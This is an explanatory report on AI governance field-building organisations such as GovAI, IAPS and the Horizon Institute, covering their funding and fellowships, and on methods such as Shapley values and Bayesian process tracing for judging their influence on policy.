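# Field-building organisations in AI governance: what they do and how to judge their effect on policy

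## What field-building organisations are and who funds them

Field-building organisations in AI governance are research centres, fellowship programmes, course providers and funders that try to give governments and companies the knowledge and staff to govern artificial intelligence. Most are small non-profits, many have offices in London or Washington, and philanthropists pay for most of the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre in London, is a useful example because it publishes fairly detailed information about itself. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024.

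AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, together with the study of them. Allan Dafoe (2022), the political scientist who founded GovAI, defines it similarly in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook. He includes both the norms and institutions around AI and the policy and research efforts "to make it go well". Dafoe wants the field to be broad, and it covers hiring algorithms, autonomous weapons, competition law and the chance that people lose control of very capable systems. This breadth has a drawback, since neither insiders nor outsiders are clear about what the field's research programmes are, according to *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review. The review sorts the work into studies that clarify problems, studies that identify options, and concrete proposals.

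### Field-building, lobbying and technical safety research

Field-building is work that enlarges or improves a field's people, knowledge and institutions. It differs from lobbying, which aims at a particular decision, such as passing a bill or dropping a clause, and fails if officials do the opposite. A fellowship that trains a future official has not failed, at least in principle, if the official later disagrees with the people who ran it.

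The line between field-building and lobbying is blurry in practice. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI rules, has an entry in the European Union's lobbying register, where it says that it develops and advocates for laws and voluntary frameworks on AI. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, which uses data from the register, lists the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the European Commission. More than 17,000 organisations are registered, according to Raphaël Kergueno (2026) in *Who really has the EU's ear?*. Yet The Future Society also takes part in training. One 2026 fellow of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked with it to support the implementation of American state laws on AI safety. GovAI, which is not a lobbying firm, has sent the US Department of Commerce comments on export controls for computer chips.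 The distinction therefore works better for activities than for organisations, since a group usually does some of both.

Technical safety research is easier to tell apart because it studies AI systems themselves, including how to make a model do what its developers intend and how to notice when it does not. Governance research asks what people and institutions should do about such systems. A 2025 report by Luca Righetti at GovAI connects the two. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but governments can't tell from a test score alone how worried to be. Righetti used historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting to estimate the risk that a test result implies. He estimated that if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also let them plan an attack, the yearly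 probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Reviewers reached similar middle estimates, with high uncertainty.

Funders keep the two kinds of work apart as well. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of the field, has a technical AI safety team with its own budget. The two overlap in staffing, since a regulator who must check a model needs people who understand models. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in government, argues that gaps in tools and staff could leave officials unable to carry out their policies, and that badly designed rules could burden research while favouring the largest AI companies.

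### The organisations and their funders

Sorting the organisations by main activity is useful, though most of them do a little of everything.

GovAI is primarily a research centre. Its 17 researchers study questions such as how AI companies should set safety thresholds and whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. It also runs three-month fellowships and lends staff to governments.

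IAPS set out with a similar pair of aims. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* promised research that ends in concrete recommendations, along with stronger "talent pipelines". The institute leans towards national security, with work on chip exports and on ways to verify that countries keep AI agreements. Rethink Priorities, a larger Californian think tank, is its legal home and handles its operations. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists people from varied backgrounds, including a US Marine Corps pilot, a German local politician, a public administration professor and a second-year undergraduate.

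The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019. It writes mainly for American national-security officials and is known for its data on Chinese technology. Oxford also has a university group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits the initiative with "translating research into regulation", citing affiliates who hold senior roles at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Safety Institute. These appointments show where affiliates went to work, but they don't establish that any of the research became regulation.

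Placement organisations don't need their own research agenda. The Horizon Institute for Public Service picks people with scientific or technical expertise, trains them briefly, and pays them while they work in a US federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. TechCongress does this for Congress alone and has placed technologists there since 2016. The host office gets an expert without paying the salary. GovAI instead seconds its own staff to other organisations. Recent hosts include Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, an economic forum of mostly rich countries.

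BlueDot Impact, also in London, runs free online courses in which beginners read a set curriculum and discuss it in small groups. A course can reach many more people than a fellowship at a much lower cost per person, but it has less effect on each of them.

Field-building organisations in AI governance have few funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That total covers malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals as well as AI. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so Good Ventures still supplies roughly four-fifths of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in rounds where several assessors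 judge applicants separately. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and finds projects for them.

The same few funders recur in the accounts of the organisations they support. According to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 GovAI had received almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, a set of charitable funds tied to the effective altruism movement. About 80% of that total came from Open Philanthropy. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI called a wider range of supporters important for its resilience and said it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser. Two years later, the institutions it thanked were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, along with individual donors who give through two online platforms.

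Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries, running costs and researcher development. IAPS says it takes no money from for-profit companies and is funded only by non-profit philanthropies and individuals. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on the field, recorded in March 2026 that IAPS also listed "allied governments" among its funders. The two statements may come from different dates, but the difference matters when judging the independence of a national security think tank. Critics think the concentration of funding threatens the range of views in the field.

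### From a speculative premise to official demand

GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that the centre began ten years ago, although Dafoe founded it under that name in 2018. Garfinkel is counting from the groups that preceded it. By GovAI's own chronology, a research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale in 2016 and a governance programme followed at Oxford in 2017. GovAI then developed inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-run risks to humanity, and left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. In announcing the move, GovAI said it could expand its field-building because the new structure was more flexible.

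In 2016 the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. Garfinkel describes the founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, as speculative at the time. Legislators were paying little attention to AI. Across 127 countries, one bill mentioning AI became law in 2016 and 37 did in 2022, according to a Stanford count in the World Economic Forum's *AI* (2024). The count includes laws that mention AI only briefly, so it probably overstates legislators' attention in the later years.

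Coefficient Giving began paying for AI safety work in 2015, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held the field back. With few projects to choose from, it mostly funded training routes and young research centres and let them explore. One early grant, $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project at Stanford to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project, whose first class had five fellows, became MATS, now one of the main training programmes for technical safety researchers. A funder looking back is more likely to mention a success like this than the grants that led nowhere.

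Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, governments were acting on AI. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries discussed the risks. The US president signed a long executive order on AI, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. GovAI's report on 2023 describes policymakers who had "quite abruptly, awakened" and felt pressure to act, but didn't know what to do and couldn't hire enough people to work it out.

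GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* calls 2024 the year when the need for its work was clearest, and the report for 2025 says the work has never been more important. GovAI has an interest in saying so because it depends on donations, and it would probably make similar claims in any year. The creation of new institutions is better evidence of the need. Britain's AI Safety Institute had to recruit staff, and former GovAI fellows were among those who took jobs there.

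### Research as a product and research as preparation

The field's best-known argument for funding AI governance research before any government has asked for it comes from Dafoe (2020), *AI Governance*, an essay that shares its title with the later handbook chapter. Dafoe argues that a general, chief executive, diplomat or head of state will at some point make a very important decision about AI, and that research has an effect only if it supplies something that helps that person choose well. Dafoe calls these things assets, and they include a technical solution, a strategic insight, a shared sense of the risks, or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker already trusts.

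Under what Dafoe calls the product model, funders pay for research to get a written answer to a specific question. COVID-19 vaccine research fits this model because everybody knew in advance what the product would be. Under the field-building model, research is valuable mostly for its effect on the researchers and the network around them. They learn the subject, people from other disciplines join them, some gain the standing to be heard, and senior staff find out which juniors are good and help them into jobs. Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value in AI governance comes from such assets. For technical AI safety, Dafoe thought the written product made up a larger share, though still less than half.

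Dafoe's argument depends on how well anyone can foresee the questions. His test case is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee why the world would need to control them. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet and American bargaining, espionage, technical details of making the weapons, and the temperaments of a few men. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it. No essay from the 1930s could have settled these matters. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for international control of AI written many years early is almost certain to fail, but that people who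 have tried to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

Who those people should be depends on which risks from AI one expects to matter most. If the main danger is a single system far more capable than humans, it makes sense to concentrate on the few companies likely to build it and on their safety staff. If AI is more like electricity, with harms that come through labour markets, military balances and surveillance, the field also needs economists, lawyers and arms-control specialists. Dafoe is unsure which view is right and calls for a "Metropolis" connected to many disciplines instead of an isolated "Island".

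Insisting on good papers may still be the best way to build a field. Governments take this approach to basic science. They award grants on the merit of the research, but justify the spending to the public by the trained people and new businesses that come with it.

Dafoe's 80% is best read as an experienced practitioner's guess. He gives no calculation for it, and at the time he directed an organisation that stood to gain if donors accepted it. His reasoning also implies that the figure will become outdated, since he concedes in a footnote that the product model fits better as problems become clearer and require a written solution. This has happened to some extent. GovAI's risk management team expects to spend much of 2026 on how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU, which is a problem that written guidance can address.

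But the two models are hard to separate, even in the clearest case of a written solution. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which spells out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is clearly a product, but Anderljung could help write it because of his years in the field, including a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, and the field-building model aims to give people this kind of experience.

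The model is hard to check. If the value of expertise will only show in a crisis that has not yet arrived, a lack of visible results today is weak evidence that an organisation is failing, and a useless organisation can explain that lack in the same way as a useful one.

### From activity to impact

Evaluators break claims like these into causal steps. An activity is what an organisation does, an output is what it produces, an outcome is what other people do differently because of it, and an impact is what changes in the world as a result.

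One example is GovAI's work on open-source AI, meaning models that a company publishes for anyone to download and modify. In 2023 its researchers studied the risks and benefits of releasing very capable models this way (the activity) and published a report (the output). GovAI says the report became the basis of a forthcoming OECD report and came up in the trilogue, the closing negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Those are outcomes, or at least the beginnings of outcomes, since a negotiator can cite a paper and then ignore it. The impact would be something like fewer dangerous releases, or useful open models that a badly designed law would have prevented. Anyone can download the report, and a determined reader could trace its citations, but the impact isn't visible.

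Even a complete chain doesn't show what would have happened if the organisation or programme had not existed, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Open-source AI was already under discussion in Washington, London and Brussels when GovAI's report came out. Without the report, the OECD might have relied on another paper and said much the same, in which case GovAI's effect would be small even though the citation is real. Or the OECD might have produced something later and worse. A donor is paying for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation, and nobody can observe that difference directly.

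It is also hard to tell how much these organisations contribute to people's careers. One of the IAPS fellows for 2026 is a British diplomat who had just finished a winter fellowship at GovAI. If he goes on to a senior job in AI policy, both organisations can truthfully count him among their alumni. But he already had ten years' experience in the Foreign Office and, before that, a spell building neural networks at NASA, so he might well have got the job without either fellowship.

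## Why influence on policy is hard to measure, and the methods for doing it

Many more people usually contribute to a law than to one official's career, so it is even harder to work out what would have happened without any one of them. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an AI moratorium from a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for years. Afterwards several groups described their part in defeating it. According to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise one coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped to collect over 25,000 petition signatures. In *Victory Dangerous AI Moratorium Struck Down*, NCOSE, which campaigns against sexual exploitation, points to a New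 York Times article that cited its analysis. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* lists faith leaders and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

All these accounts can be true and still leave the credit unclear. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn had reportedly agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, the day before the vote. By that evening she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove it. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), senators had already cut the moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money. The 99 votes are probably weak evidence of how close the fight was, since few senators want to be on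 the losing side of a vote that is already decided. If Blackburn's switch settled the matter, whoever persuaded her had a large effect and the petition may have had almost none, unless the petition and the governors were what persuaded her.

### Other reasons the effect is hard to see

Advocacy can take decades to produce results. "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt, compares two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform lost badly in the early 1990s, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and got their law in 2010. An evaluator in 2000 would have seen a failed bill and many studies. Advocates of a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions also worked for more than a decade, with support from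 big companies and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. Wins may also not last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous when it passed, but was gradually undone over the following years.

Much influence is also confidential. GovAI reports that its researchers handled a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, from AI companies writing safety policies and from government bodies writing public policy. Companies seldom name the people who commented on a draft, and officials who disclose private advice may stop receiving it. Advisers who keep their work confidential will therefore look less influential than those who publicise it.

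Organisations also choose which figures to publish. The Institute for Law & AI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) opens by reporting more than 30 publications, staff growth from 20 to 28, and a rise in applications to one fellowship from 638 to 6,089. Fellows on its EU law programme gave an average score of 9.6 for how likely they were to recommend it. These figures are useful for running an institute, but they don't show that any law changed, and applications might have risen because more people want to work on AI. Failures are harder to find in material written for donors, who need to know whether three successes came from five attempts or fifty.

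Citations can also mislead, because officials sometimes cite a paper to justify a decision they have already made. In 2025, GovAI researchers forecast how many AI models will exceed various training-compute thresholds by 2028. Such a threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies to a model, and the EU had already set one in its AI Act. If an official cited the forecast to defend the EU's threshold, the citation would support an earlier choice, but it would count the same as a citation of a paper that changed someone's mind.

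Finally, the policy may be bad. GovAI has also studied what inference scaling means for governance. Inference scaling is spending more computation each time a model answers a question, instead of only during training. If much of a model's ability comes from this computation, a rule based on training compute will miss some of the systems legislators wanted to cover. An organisation that had persuaded a government to adopt such a rule would have had a lot of influence but might have done little good. People also disagree about which policies are good. Anyone who thought fifty sets of state AI laws would be a disaster would think ARI's victory did harm.

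### The counterfactual formula

Evaluators often write an organisation's effect on a policy like this:

counterfactual impact = (probability of the policy with the organisation − probability of the policy without it) × value of the policy

Suppose a research centre raises the chance that a law passes from 40% to 45%. If the law is worth 100 units of benefit, the centre's impact is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. If there is instead a 70% chance that the law is worth 100 units and a 30% chance that it does 60 units of harm, its expected value is 52 units and the centre's impact falls to 2.6. If the chance that the law is good is only 35%, its expected value is −4 and the centre's impact is −0.2, even though the centre is equally persuasive in all three cases.

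The formula covers only whether a policy happens. An organisation might instead bring a law forward by two years, or replace an unworkable definition with a workable one. The evaluator then has to compare the value of the world with the organisation's work to its value without that work, which is how *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines counterfactual impact in general.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability that a policy would have come about without the organisation, because other people would then have acted differently. In Sempere's example, a malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets. Without it, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets, but it now spends that money on something half as useful. The charity's contribution is worth $750,000 of nets. Similarly, if GovAI had never existed, some of its researchers would probably have worked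 on AI policy elsewhere, and its funders might have paid for another centre. Assuming that everyone else would have acted the same without GovAI therefore overstates its effect.

### Splitting the credit

Even if we knew every counterfactual, the organisations' individual impacts might not add up to the value of the law. Suppose organisations A and B both worked on a law worth 100. If either could have got it passed alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the law would not have passed if neither had existed. Sempere's example of this is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If the law needed both organisations, each can truthfully claim the full 100, and a funder who adds up their reports will count 200.

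The Shapley value is a way of splitting the total. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced it in 1951 for games in which players cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. In practice one imagines the organisations joining the effort one at a time, notes how much the outcome improves when A joins, does this for every possible order, and takes the average. With two organisations there are only two orders, so:

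A's share = ½ × (value with A alone) + ½ × (value with both − value with B alone)

If either A or B alone would have been enough, A adds 100 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, an average of 50. If both were needed, A adds nothing when it joins first and 100 when it joins second, so the average is again 50. The last row of the table covers a case in which A alone would have secured a benefit of 60, B alone 20, and both together 70.

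| Situation | A alone | B alone | Both | Counterfactual impact of A and B | Shapley shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either would suffice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Unequal, overlapping help | 60 | 20 | 70 | 50 and 10 | 55 and 15 |

The Shapley shares always add up to the total. Interchangeable organisations get equal shares, and an organisation that never makes a difference gets nothing. Sempere thinks people should use these shares to decide what to do as well as to assign credit. For example, two donors with $1,000 each could jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15. Both therefore prefer it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20.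 With Shapley shares, each donor gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project or 10 from a separate one, so both choose the separate projects.

This is a good argument against donors ignoring each other, but not for using Shapley shares to choose the next grant. Suppose a law worth $100 million needs work from ten organisations, nine have finished, and the tenth needs $20 million. The tenth organisation's share of the credit is only $10 million, but refusing the grant would lose the full $100 million, so the funder needs the counterfactual here. The two rows of the table that show 50 and 50 have the same problem. In one, either organisation would suffice, so a funder could close one and lose nothing, while in the other both are needed, so closing one would lose the law.

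The shares also depend on who counts as a single actor. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a small charity's reminders raise this to 35%. If the government counts as one actor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 for the same work. The EU's institutions could also count as one actor or several, and neither choice is obviously right.

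A Shapley calculation requires an estimate of what every combination of organisations would have achieved. Twenty organisations can be combined in more than a million ways, and nobody has observed any but the one that happened. For a coalition the size of ARI's, the calculation is not feasible unless the evaluator groups most of the members together.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for programmes that can't be tested by experiment. AI governance fits this description because nobody can randomly assign research centres to some parliaments and not others. Mayne's short 2008 guide for ILAC, *Contribution Analysis*, sets out the method in six steps. These could be applied to GovAI's report on open-source AI, which GovAI says became the basis of an OECD report.

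1. Set out the attribution problem. "How much of the OECD's advice did GovAI cause?" probably has no answer. "Is it reasonable to conclude that GovAI made a difference to the advice?" might have one. The evaluator also decides how much confidence the donor needs and lists other influences, such as rival papers and lobbying by companies that release open models.
2. Develop a theory of change, meaning an account of how the work should lead to the result, with the assumptions and risks at each link. Here OECD staff read the report, use its analysis, and publish advice that governments then follow. One risk is that governments pay no attention to the advice.
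3. Gather the existing evidence on whether each link held and how strong the other influences were.
4. Assemble the story and look for its weak links. GovAI's own statement gives some support to the link with the OECD. The link from the OECD to better national rules has much less behind it.
5. Seek more evidence where the story is weak, for example by interviewing the OECD's drafters and the people who wanted different advice.
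6. Revise the story, and go back to the fourth step if it is still weak.

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on what earlier research has established. In the lightest version, which Mayne calls "minimalist", the evaluator checks that the theory is sound and that the organisation delivered its outputs. This is enough for a vaccination programme, because earlier research has shown that the vaccine works, so counting injections is nearly as good as counting immune people. Nobody has shown that publishing a given number of policy papers reliably improves law by a given amount, so a donor can learn much less from a list of publications than from a list of injections. Mayne's more demanding versions require evidence that the programme changed the behaviour of the people it dealt with directly, and then evidence about the final results.

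According to Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide to evaluating advocacy, contribution analysis works better for describing the roles that different actors played than for establishing attribution or calculating return on investment. A donor therefore can't use it to choose between funding GovAI and funding malaria nets. Mayne also wants the key players to find the story credible, but this is a weak check in a small field, where the organisation, its funder and a friendly official may all sincerely agree on a flattering story.

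### Process tracing

Process tracing is stricter about what counts as good evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence that fits the favoured explanation is not diagnostic if it fits the rival explanations equally well.

An evaluator begins with a precise claim, such as "the definition of a high-risk model in this law came from the institute's paper", and then lists other possible explanations. Officials may have settled on the definition before the paper appeared, another group may have supplied it, or the officials and the institute may both have taken it from an older technical standard. Evaluators at the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group then work out what evidence each step in the supposed chain of influence would have left, look for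 it, and revise the theory where the evidence goes against it. Evaluators should investigate the other explanations as thoroughly as the original claim, though it is easy to spend far less time on them.

Collier sorts evidence into four tests. The table applies them to the claim about the definition.

| Test | Example of evidence | If the evidence is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A drafter attended the paper's launch | Slight support | Slight doubt |
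| Hoop | The paper was available before officials wrote the definition | The claim survives, unconfirmed | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A drafter's email copies the definition from the paper | The claim is confirmed | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file gives the paper as the only source | The claim is confirmed and the rivals fail | The claim fails |

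Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and in a note added in 2019 he points out that rival explanations can be true together. For example, the paper may have supplied the definition while a lobbying campaign got it through committee. He teaches the method with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. The equivalent here would be officials leaving a definition unchanged after the paper came out.

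Most evidence falls somewhere between these types, and the Bayesian version of process tracing handles this by putting numbers on it. EBA (2021), a Swedish expert group on aid, published an account of how the version developed out of work at Oxfam, and of its use in an evaluation of policy influence. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

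Suppose an evaluator starts with a 0.3 probability that the definition came from the paper, which gives odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. The evaluator then finds an email in which a drafter copies the definition. Such an email might turn up half the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, so it is ten times as likely if the claim is true. The odds rise to about 4.3 and the probability to 0.81. Suppose instead that the evaluator finds nearly the same definition in a draft older than the paper. If this is ten times as likely when the claim is false, the odds drop to about 0.043 and the probability to 0.04.

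Failing to find evidence also counts, though usually for less. If the evaluator looks for the email and doesn't find it, that result is 50% likely if the claim is true and 95% likely if it is false, so the probability of the claim falls from 0.3 to 0.18. The final probability depends on the starting one. Finding the email raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.53, and a probability of 0.5 to 0.91. Evaluators can't treat several accounts from one source as independent evidence. If five officials all heard the story from the institute's director, their accounts are worth about as much as one.

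All these probabilities are judgements, and two honest evaluators could choose different ones, but a critic can see which number to dispute. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes writing down the expected evidence in advance as a way to reduce confirmation bias, and gives an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as an example of the method in use.

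The 0.81 is the probability that the paper contributed, so it shouldn't go into the counterfactual formula, which needs the amount by which the organisation changed the chance of the policy. An evaluator could be 99% sure that a definition came from a paper even if the legislature would otherwise have used an equally good one from somewhere else. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, part of a toolkit from the development research institute IIED, warns that the method can't estimate an intervention's net effect. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* combines the two methods and also states that its aim is to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, not to measure that impact.

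### Judging the organisation instead of the win

Teles and Schmitt would mostly give up on evaluating individual projects and have funders evaluate the advocates instead, above all their strategic capacity, meaning their ability to notice political changes, understand opponents and adapt. They argue that a funder can infer little from the tactics behind a past win, because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everybody did it. They also think luck obscures most of what any single result could show. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both men more than a decade later, Teles compares political change to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates can make sure there is a bullet in the gun but have very little control over when it fires.

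Suppose good organisations win 20% of their campaigns, weak ones win 10%, and a funder thinks a given organisation is equally likely to be either. By Bayes's rule, one win would raise the probability that the organisation is good from 50% to 67%, while one defeat would lower it from 50% to only 47%. A long record would be much more informative, but a centre that works on AI legislation may get only a few real chances to win in a decade.

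Teles and Schmitt want funders to judge whole portfolios of grants over the longest period they can, and to employ grantmakers who know the politics and read what their grantees write. These grantmakers should work like intelligence analysts, weighing many unreliable sources against each other. Teles and Schmitt also want funders to count benefits that go to other organisations. For example, they treat it as a success that an American magazine's fellowship for young writers regularly lost people to more prominent employers. This fits field-building organisations well, since AI governance fellowships exist largely to send fellows to ministries, companies and other institutes.

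Strategic capacity is easy to claim. An organisation's supporters can credit every win to its capacity and blame every loss on luck, so no result can prove them wrong. Teles says in the interview that the article was meant as a shield against "nonsense" from donors, but it can also protect weak organisations. The article's evidence for trusting grantmakers is also thin. It cites conservative American foundations, whose staff read their grantees' work instead of asking for metrics, and says that events have proved them right many times. These foundations succeeded, so to know whether the approach works, one would also need to count the foundations that trusted their own judgement and wasted the money.

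Without an outside check, judgements of this kind can easily come to reflect reputation. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that organisations competing for money may judge each other too harshly, that friends may judge each other too kindly, and that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. They still think insiders get a reasonably accurate idea of who does good work. This may be less true in AI governance, where a few funders pay for most of the organisations and staff move between them. GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025, so a funder who asks an official about GovAI may well be asking a former GovAI fellow. Advocates also confide only in people they trust, so a grantmaker who has known an organisation for ten years hears more than an outside evaluator, but also has a reason to defend past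 grants.

*Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, presents a framework for rating advocacy projects on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, as a complement to expert judgement. The ratings are still opinions, but a grantmaker who has to give nine of them can't rely on a general sense that the team is excellent. An evaluator who replied to Teles and Schmitt in the same publication asks clients to spell out how they think change will happen, then checks during the work to find out which assumption was wrong. A grantmaker could test judgements about an organisation's capacity in the same way, by writing down before a grant what the organisation will probably do if a bill collapses or a new government takes office, and having a colleague score the prediction later.

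The most useful check may be to have someone other than the organisation choose which cases to study. If a centre has run sixty projects and advertises five successes, ten projects drawn at random will probably include at most one of the five, and process tracing on those ten would give a much fairer picture than five case studies in an annual report. The evaluator should also interview officials who rejected the centre's advice, and could ask experts to rate its memos with the names removed. Teles worries that an organisation's measures of its own work turn into an audit once a donor starts looking at them. If the next grant depended on the sample, the centre's leaders would have a strong reason to hide their failures, so it would be better to choose an evaluator who has no say in that grant.

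## Training and placing people

Fellowships should be easier to evaluate than laws, because a legislature votes on a bill once, while a fellowship accepts dozens of people a year and rejects thousands. An evaluator can therefore compare the careers of accepted applicants with those of similar rejected ones. Researchers have done this for fellowships in other parts of government. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI governance, where most available figures give only the share of alumni who went on to relevant jobs.

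### A research fellowship step by step

GovAI ran its three-month Seasonal Fellowship three times in 2025, twice in London and once, for the first time, in Washington.

GovAI has no trouble attracting applicants. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. The number of people admitted is less clear, because the talent chapter of its annual report gives 81 seasonal fellows and the director's foreword gives 74. GovAI doesn't explain the difference. The foreword refers to a full-time programme, so it may leave out seven part-time fellows, but that is a guess. The higher figure works out to about 220 applications per place.

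MATS, the technical safety programme that grew out of the Stanford side project, gives an unusually detailed account of how it chooses people (MATS, 2026). It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against written rubrics. On the experimental research track, research skills counted for half of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors and the mentors ranked them. About 120 got offers.

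A GovAI fellow chooses a research project and works on it under supervision. The fellowship also includes seminars and question sessions with experts, and time to meet other researchers and officials. The project gives the fellow a piece of writing and a supervisor who can vouch for it. The seminars help someone who knows a field such as competition law but has never thought about chip exports. People hear about job openings through their contacts, so a newcomer who has spent three months around think-tank staff and officials will probably hear about more of them than someone who reads job boards.

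GovAI's 2025 fellows went on to jobs at government bodies, think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and AI companies. By GovAI's count, about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term AI governance job one year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, which GovAI takes to include technical AI safety. Some of the 40% may therefore return to AI governance or be doing equally useful work. The 60% figure must come almost entirely from earlier, smaller cohorts, because hardly anyone from 2025 had been out of the programme for a year when GovAI published it.

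### Placements in government

Fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service do policy jobs instead of research projects. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. From January to March, successful applicants take a remote course on how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The course is part-time, so they can fit it around a job or a degree, and it ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on technology policy.

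In April and May the fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. When a fellow starts work, usually in the summer, the host office directs the fellow's work and Horizon pays the salary, which critics have attacked as a conflict of interest. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, for six months, on a base salary of $78,000. Fellows with at least three years' experience or a PhD earn $130,000 for a year, with a possible second term, and a new senior tier pays $190,000 or more. Every fellow also gets a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A fellow in the middle tier therefore costs about $150,000 a year, before Horizon's own staff costs.

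The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (deadline February 2026). Horizon reports that it finds a host for nearly every fellow, but this is weak evidence of how much hosts value the fellows, because an office has little reason to turn down an expert who costs it nothing. Horizon also reports that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship.

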